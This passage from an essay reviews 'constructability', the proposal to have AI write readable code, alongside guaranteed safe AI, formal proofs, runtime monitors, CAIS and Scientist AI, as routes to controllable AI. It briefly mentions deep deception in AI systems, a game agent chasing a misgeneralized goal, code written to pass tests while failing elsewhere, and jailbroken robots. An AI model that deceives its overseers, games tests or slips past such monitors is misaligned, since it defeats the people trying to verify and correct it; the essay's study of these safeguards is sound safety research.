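*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, to write programs that played 16 one-player text games. The programs averaged a reward of 0.870, against 0.844 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 when it reasoned at length about each move. GPT-5.2 did better on five games, the programs did better on three, and they tied on eight. The programs' clearer advantage was in cost, since they ran almost for free, while testing GPT-5.2 with and without long reasoning cost about $640. By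 Leike's measure this is a strongly negative tax, although the comparison is with a general-purpose model and not with a network trained for each game. *AutoHarness* left out games of free-form dialogue, and it did not try pure code on two-player games because those require reasoning about an opponent.

The fairest comparison comes from engineering. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) compared programs written by coding agents with networks trained by reinforcement learning on 13 simulated problems. In each problem, a controller must calm a moving fluid, for example by blowing small jets of air to reduce drag. The coding agents had the same simulation budget as the reinforcement-learning methods and could not look inside the simulator or use trained networks. Their best programs beat the best network on eight problems, matched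 it on two and did worse on three. In a turbulent channel, the program cut drag by nearly 40%, compared with about 30% for the network.

One of the winning programs, which controls a falling film of liquid, measures the average, slope, curvature and end value of the waves upstream, combines them and waits 11 steps before acting, roughly the time a wave takes to arrive. An engineer can understand that structure, but the weights used to combine the four measurements, such as −0.5847514 and 0.9217264, are simply the values that worked, as in a neural network. Garnier and colleagues warn against reading the combination as a model of the physics.

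### What access to the source code adds

In the largest study, *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent could read the source code of each simulated environment. With that access, its programs beat reinforcement learning that builds no model of its environment on 15 of 16 tasks, which included StarCraft combat, navigating small grid worlds and landing a spacecraft. Methods that do learn such a model still beat the agent's programs on four tasks, including both with a two-legged walking robot.

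When Zhang and colleagues took away the source code, which real kitchens and roads do not have, the agent still beat the model-free networks on most tasks. It did worse than it had with the code on eight tasks, the same on five and slightly better on three. The source code mattered much more when the agent had to work from old recordings and could not practise. On one set of kitchen recordings with few complete successes, programs written with the source code finished all four chores in 92% of trials, compared with 3% for programs written without it.

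The work from recordings also shows best where code falls behind:

| Type of task | Best trained method | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a point through a maze | 62.0 | 176.9 |
| Walking a four-legged robot through a maze | 63.0 | 71.7 |
| Kitchen chores | 54.4 | 90.2 |
| Running and hopping | 80.6 | 59.9 |
| Handling objects with a robot hand | 34.8 | 17.4 |

The programs did well on tasks that depend mostly on planning, such as choosing a route or ordering chores, and badly on tasks that need fine, continuous control of many joints. This is roughly what we would expect from the history of GOFAI, because people find it easy to describe a route but can't explain how they keep their balance.

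One program for a running robot also stretches the meaning of "code". To choose an action in state x, it uses kernel ridge regression, a standard statistical method with the general form

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

Here each xᵢ is a recorded state, k measures how similar it is to the present one, and the weights αᵢ are fitted to the recordings. The program matched the average score of its demonstrations after learning from only 10 of them. Although it contains no neural network and anyone can read the formula, its behaviour comes from fitted weights and up to 10,000 recorded moments, so reading the program tells a reviewer little about what the robot will do. Banning neural networks is therefore not enough to make a system readable.

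The results gave more support to Segerie and Gédéon's hope that code would be easy to modify. In the grid worlds, programs written for a view of 7 by 7 squares failed almost completely when the view shrank to 5 by 5. After the agent revised each program once, with no further practice, success returned to between 98% and 100%. In one StarCraft battle, revision did not help. With shorter sight, the original program won 4% of the time and the revised one under 2%, while trained networks won 95%.

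### Photographs and language

None of these programs had to recognise objects in ordinary photographs or write free-form text. Weng's programs for the shooting game Doom read the screen, but they found enemies and supplies by colour and brightness, which works because the game draws the same object in much the same way every time. Weng cannot currently imagine an agent solving ImageNet in pure Python, and suggests using small specialised networks for perception and code for rules, tests and safety limits. This is very close to the hybrid system Segerie and Gédéon proposed two years earlier.

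A result from flow control suggests that the difficulty extends beyond photographs. When Garnier and colleagues gave an agent measurements from the whole fluid instead of a few sensors, its best controller's score fell from −0.12 to −0.33, on a scale where a trained network scored about zero. The extra measurements increased the number of possible rules, and the agent did not find the good ones. Neural networks are especially good at working out which combinations of thousands of raw numbers matter.

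OpenAI researchers have measured how much extra computation a more readable neural language model needs. In November 2025, they described weight-sparse transformers, small language models trained with most of their weights held at zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. The researchers could trace compact circuits in these models for simple tasks, such as closing a quoted string in Python with the right kind of quotation mark. But the models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. Nobody has yet built even a weak general language model in plain code, so that approach might need less computation or might not work at all.

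In April 2024, Segerie and Gédéon wrote in a comment under their post that taking GPT-5 apart step by step until it became a hybrid version of GPT-2 "seems possible to us". A commenter suggested rebuilding a much smaller model in code. It would be one of the story-writing TinyStories models, with fewer than 10 million parameters, perhaps in a version whose weights can take only two or three values. GPT-2's smallest version is more than ten times larger. The commenter asked for a convincing argument, not a formal proof, that the edited program would behave as promised. Researchers could also measure the loss in performance directly by comparing how well the code and the original network predict the next word in stories that weren't used to build either one.

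## Whether readable parts make a safe system

Segerie and Gédéon do not claim that readable code would be safe in every setting. They want the AI that writes the code kept in a laboratory and its programs audited. They also want an international agreement to keep every "powerful" AI inside a lab, since careful auditing achieves little if a competitor can release a code-writing AI.

Segerie and Gédéon admit that this arrangement looks "very unstable" and that the world does not seem to be heading towards it, but they reply that coordination would be necessary even without their plan. If so, much of the safety would come from the agreement to coordinate. Constructability would provide something useful to release in the meantime, which might make that agreement easier to keep. Segerie and Gédéon consider their argument for safety "a bit weaker" than their argument that the method could work.

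Gédéon and Segerie's largest assumption is that they can neglect deep deception, which arises from the way a system's parts interact. Segerie had cited this possibility in 2023 to argue against interpretability. A year later, the pair set it aside as "probably overestimated", though they granted that the only way they knew to prevent it in a general superhuman system was formal proof inside giant simulations. The assumption is easy to accept for a program that washes dishes, but much harder for a readable version of GPT-7, which they also discuss.

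Readable code helps more with simpler failures. In one experiment, an AI learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the AI still ran to the right. A reviewer could spot that mistake in a program whose goal was written as "go right".

### Many services or one agent

Segerie and Gédéon would release a kind of AI that Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, described in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler argued that very advanced AI could be a large collection of services rather than a single agent with its own goals. He called this Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and then stop. Developing a new service is also a series of tasks, including collecting data, proposing designs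 and testing them. As AI takes over those tasks, the collection could improve quickly and eventually do any job people want done.

Segerie and Gédéon give the example of Alexa++, a humanoid housekeeper with one function for doing the dishes and another for walking the dog. They contrast it with Figure 01, a humanoid robot that they say "could kill you if your neighbor jailbreaks it". Drexler's services could be opaque neural networks, safe because of the limits on their tasks and the way people combine them. Segerie and Gédéon would also make the services readable.

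They go too far in saying that such a robot would not be able to kill. An arm that can lift a heavy pan can injure someone by accident, even if the program contains no function for attacking people. And if one function leaves oil heating on the stove and another sends the robot out to walk the dog, the house may burn down even though both functions worked as intended.

The usual objection to CAIS is that people will turn their tools into agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), which predates Drexler's report, that companies will prefer an AI that acts by itself because it is faster than one that waits for a person to approve each step. Such an AI can also become more capable, because it can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues more briefly, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that somebody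 will ask the tool what action would be best, have it write the answer as commands for a robot, and run the whole thing in a loop.

This has already happened with LLMs, since a coding agent is more or less an LLM in such a loop. But the loop only works with a tool that can work out what to do next, and a dishwashing function cannot. The objection therefore applies mainly to the coder in the laboratory and to the part of the robot housekeeper that decides what to do when. If owners want to give instructions like "get the house ready for guests", that part has to make plans, and the better it plans, the more the robot resembles an agent.

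Richard Ngo raised a different doubt in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He pointed out that some jobs, such as running a company, take years and offer few chances to practise. He expected AI to learn such jobs by carrying over general skills from elsewhere, which favours one broadly trained system over many narrow ones. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) offers a possible answer, in which some models propose plans, others criticise them, people choose between them, and agents carry out bounded pieces of the chosen plan. Long projects would then not need a single planner with lasting goals. This deals less well with Gwern's point about competition, because a company in a hurry could skip the step where people choose.

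A comment under the constructability post describes three long-term paths. It is written as "we", but it does not appear among Gédéon's own comments on LessWrong, so Segerie probably posted it. Segerie and Gédéon rate the paths as follows:

| Path | What it involves | Feasibility | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI Services | Many small readable programs, such as those in the housekeeper | Very feasible | Very safe, but unstable in the very long run |
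| "Liberation" | An LLM writes a readable system more capable than itself | Feasible | Unsafe, but could enable a "pivotal act" |
| "Guided meditation" | People and LLMs gradually take a large model apart and rebuild it in readable form | Very hard | Fairly safe, and could replace deep learning with something safer |

A pivotal act is a decisive step that makes the world lastingly safer from dangerous AI, for example by stopping anyone else from building it. The authors prefer the services path and think "we can probably have a nice world" without general AI at large. They did not consider these long-term plans a core part of constructability.

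The ratings are rather odd, because it is hard to see why writing a readable system better than GPT-7 should be easier than slowly taking GPT-5 apart. Liberation would also require the method to outperform deep learning, which the authors expect it would not do.

### What a proof would add

The idea of dividing up an AI's work also led to a stricter plan. In December 2022 the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, proposed the Open Agency Architecture (OAA). People and AI systems would build a formal model of the world and state which outcomes are unacceptable. AI would then look for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and could use it only with a proof that it kept the risk of those outcomes acceptably low in the model. Segerie co-wrote a long explanation of this plan in 2023, and davidad later gave feedback on the constructability post.

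*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) groups davidad's plan with similar proposals. Each has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's actions would affect the world, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

A household robot is one of their examples, though they only outline it. Suppose that it carries things across a kitchen at speed v, takes t seconds to react and brakes at a rate a. The safety specification is that the robot must never be moving when it touches a person. The world model does not try to predict where a child will go. It assumes only that nobody moves faster than u, that the robot's sensors see everyone, and that the floor gives enough grip to brake at rate a. The verifier works out the worst case, in which the child runs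 straight at the robot. To stop in time, the robot must start braking when the child is still at least this far away:

D = vt + v²/(2a) + u(t + v/a)

The first two terms are the distance the robot covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the child covers in the same time. With v = 0.5 metres per second, t = 0.2 seconds, a = 1 metre per second squared and u = 2 metres per second, D is 1.625 metres. If the robot always brakes when someone comes within 1.7 metres, the verifier can prove that it meets the specification.

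A reviewer could understand that rule immediately in plain code. But a pull request that changed 1.7 to 1.5 would be just as readable, and the robot could then hit the child. People would notice only if they did the calculation or happened to test the worst case. Readable code lets people see what a program does, but they must still work out whether that is safe.

The proof assumes a dry floor. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake only half as hard, D rises to 2.75 metres and the 1.7-metre rule is no longer enough, even though the proof is still mathematically correct. The specification also leaves out the pan of boiling water that the robot might spill when it stops suddenly.

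Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the first kind of error. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that they can prove safe in the model will be safe in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each trip across the kitchen counts as a step and ε is one in 1,000, this gives about 90% for 100 trips and 37% for 1,000. These are lower limits, and the real figures may be much better, but a proof guarantees little over years of use unless the model is very good.

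The robot could be a black box. Dalrymple and colleagues do not mind how developers produce the AI, provided the verifier can show that it, or its output, meets the specification. They prefer a readable world model, and suggest that one way to get it is to have LLMs write it as programs that human experts then audit. This is close to constructability, except that the readable code describes the kitchen rather than how the robot makes decisions.

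They also grade each part by how much safety it would provide. World models run from level 0 to level 5, and the video generator that Segerie and Gédéon would use as a simulator matches level 1, a trained black-box simulator. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10, where unit tests and automated attempts to break the program would reach about level 4 and strong guarantees need at least level 8. By this standard, constructability is not a form of guaranteed safe AI, although Gédéon and Segerie presented it at a seminar series on the subject.

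### Proof or legibility

Segerie and Gédéon contrast their approach with davidad's: "he wants proof; we only want transparency." They prefer transparency because legible code should be orders of magnitude easier to produce than a proof about it. They also argue that a proof is often unreliable because its model has to be very detailed and extremely close to reality.

Andrew Dickson develops the second reason at length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system follows given rules. Engineers used it on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. They proved that the software would not fail from certain internal bugs, but the proof did not cover the parachute, the weather or a faulty transistor. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to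 software, so perfect software would leave most of the risk in place.

Biology is harder still. Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed DNA-making machines that come with a proof that they cannot make anything harmful. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to a person would take a simulation of the whole body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A commenter objected that nobody had proposed predicting this, and that the aim was to check narrower questions, such as whether a machine can make certain known pathogens. That is a fair defence of the narrower checks, but they do not help with a virus that nobody has seen before, which is the case people worry about most with advanced AI.

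Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, thinks that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and that this time might be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for today's verification tools. This last point favours constructability, since Dalrymple and colleagues report that modular and more interpretable components are easier to verify.

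Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann mainly replies that a world model has to be accurate but need not be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be entirely true without giving the exact temperature. The kitchen model works the same way, because it allows for every path the child might take. Ammann calls this a sound overapproximation, a model that may include things that will never happen but leaves out nothing that could. Such a model also doesn't need complete data about the starting situation.

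For cases where the model is still wrong, Ammann suggests a runtime monitor, a program that compares what happens with what the model predicted. If the robot brakes more slowly than expected, the monitor hands control to a simpler and more cautious program. In one such design, the verifier only has to prove that the cautious program could still recover from wherever the clever controller leads over the next few steps, rather than that the clever controller is always safe. Readable code would suit the cautious program because it can be short and doesn't have to do housework very well.

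The reply is convincing for the kitchen, where an upper limit on how fast a child can move is easy to defend, but less so for DNA or for a chatbot's effect on politics. A model that allowed for everything a new virus might do would have to rule out almost every new sequence, leaving the machine safe but nearly useless.

But Dickson's criticism does not give readable code an advantage either. A reviewer who reads a DNA machine's screening program has no better way of knowing what an unfamiliar sequence will do. Reviewers also rely on a model of the world, but they keep most of it in their heads. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every plan for safe AI depends on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. For example, someone who has to write "braking rate: 1" is a little more likely to ask whether that rate holds on a wet floor.

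### After proofs became cheaper

The claim that proofs are much harder to produce was reasonable in April 2024, when they took a great deal of specialist work. By late 2026 AI systems could write long proofs that a computer checks line by line. People relying on such a proof do not need to understand it. They need to trust only the specification, the model and the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines of human-written code. This is an advantage over plain code when a program is too long for anyone to read in full. Proofs about a large program are still hard to produce, but the extra effort is probably much smaller than Segerie and Gédéon supposed.

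The change affected davidad's own work. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, which davidad designed to put these ideas into practice. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, davidad said the programme had dropped its plan to pay a team to develop specialised AI because general models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs. Davidad also argued that proofs are harder to cheat on than tests, since an AI can write code that passes its tests but fails elsewhere, while a proof has to cover every case.

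Ammann now directs the programme, which is due to end in late 2027. Ammann's revised plan from May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, puts cybersecurity first. An earlier American programme had shown that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even when it was running on a helicopter with people aboard. The world-model problem is also smallest for software, because the code is much of the world that the proof has to describe. Dickson had recommended this use of formal verification in 2024.

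The revised plan also acknowledges some difficulties the critics raised. As AI writes more of the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to read carefully. ARIA is therefore funding tools to point out hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Another open problem, which Dickson raised as an objection, is how an outsider can know that a proof is about the machine in front of them. Readable code has the same problem, since a buyer cannot easily tell whether a robot is running the program the auditors approved.

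Neither plan has made much political progress. The original programme aimed for an agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions against a formal model. Ammann writes that a timely international consensus on this has become less likely, and the programme now focuses on making society more resilient. Segerie and Gédéon's proposed agreement to keep powerful AI in laboratories would require at least as much from governments.

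### Extracted code and Scientist AI

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose another approach in the guaranteed safe AI family. They would train a neural network on a task, extract what it has learned as ordinary code, and then prove that the code is safe. Nobody would have to deploy the network itself. This avoids asking an LLM to write down skills that people cannot describe, which may be the hardest part of constructability, but it depends on interpretability tools that can turn a network into a program.

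So far, those tools work on very small problems. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues trained small networks on 62 simple algorithmic tasks, such as adding binary numbers, and automatically converted what the networks had learned into Python. The method succeeded on 32 of the tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 could not solve by writing code directly. Extraction and code-writing can therefore complement each other, and Segerie and Gédéon could use both. But these results provide little evidence about networks that recognise flowers or write essays, because it is unclear whether a short program exists for those tasks.

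Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes a "Scientist AI", a trained network that would explain the world and answer questions about it but have no goals and take no actions. It would not need readable code. It would weigh many possible theories by their probability given the data, so that it remains uncertain when several theories fit. Other systems could use it to estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, and refrain from acting when the probability is too high. Bengio hopes that the theories, at least, could be put into a form that people can inspect.

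For the kitchen robot, a Scientist AI might consider both a dry floor and a wet one even if nobody had thought to mention water. That is an advantage over a fixed model and over a reviewer's memory. But a machine that accurately predicts the effects of any action is also the kind of tool that Hatfield-Dodds thinks people will put in a loop, by asking it which action would best achieve what they want. Alexa++ would be much harder to misuse in this way, because a program that can only wash dishes and walk a dog can't answer that question.
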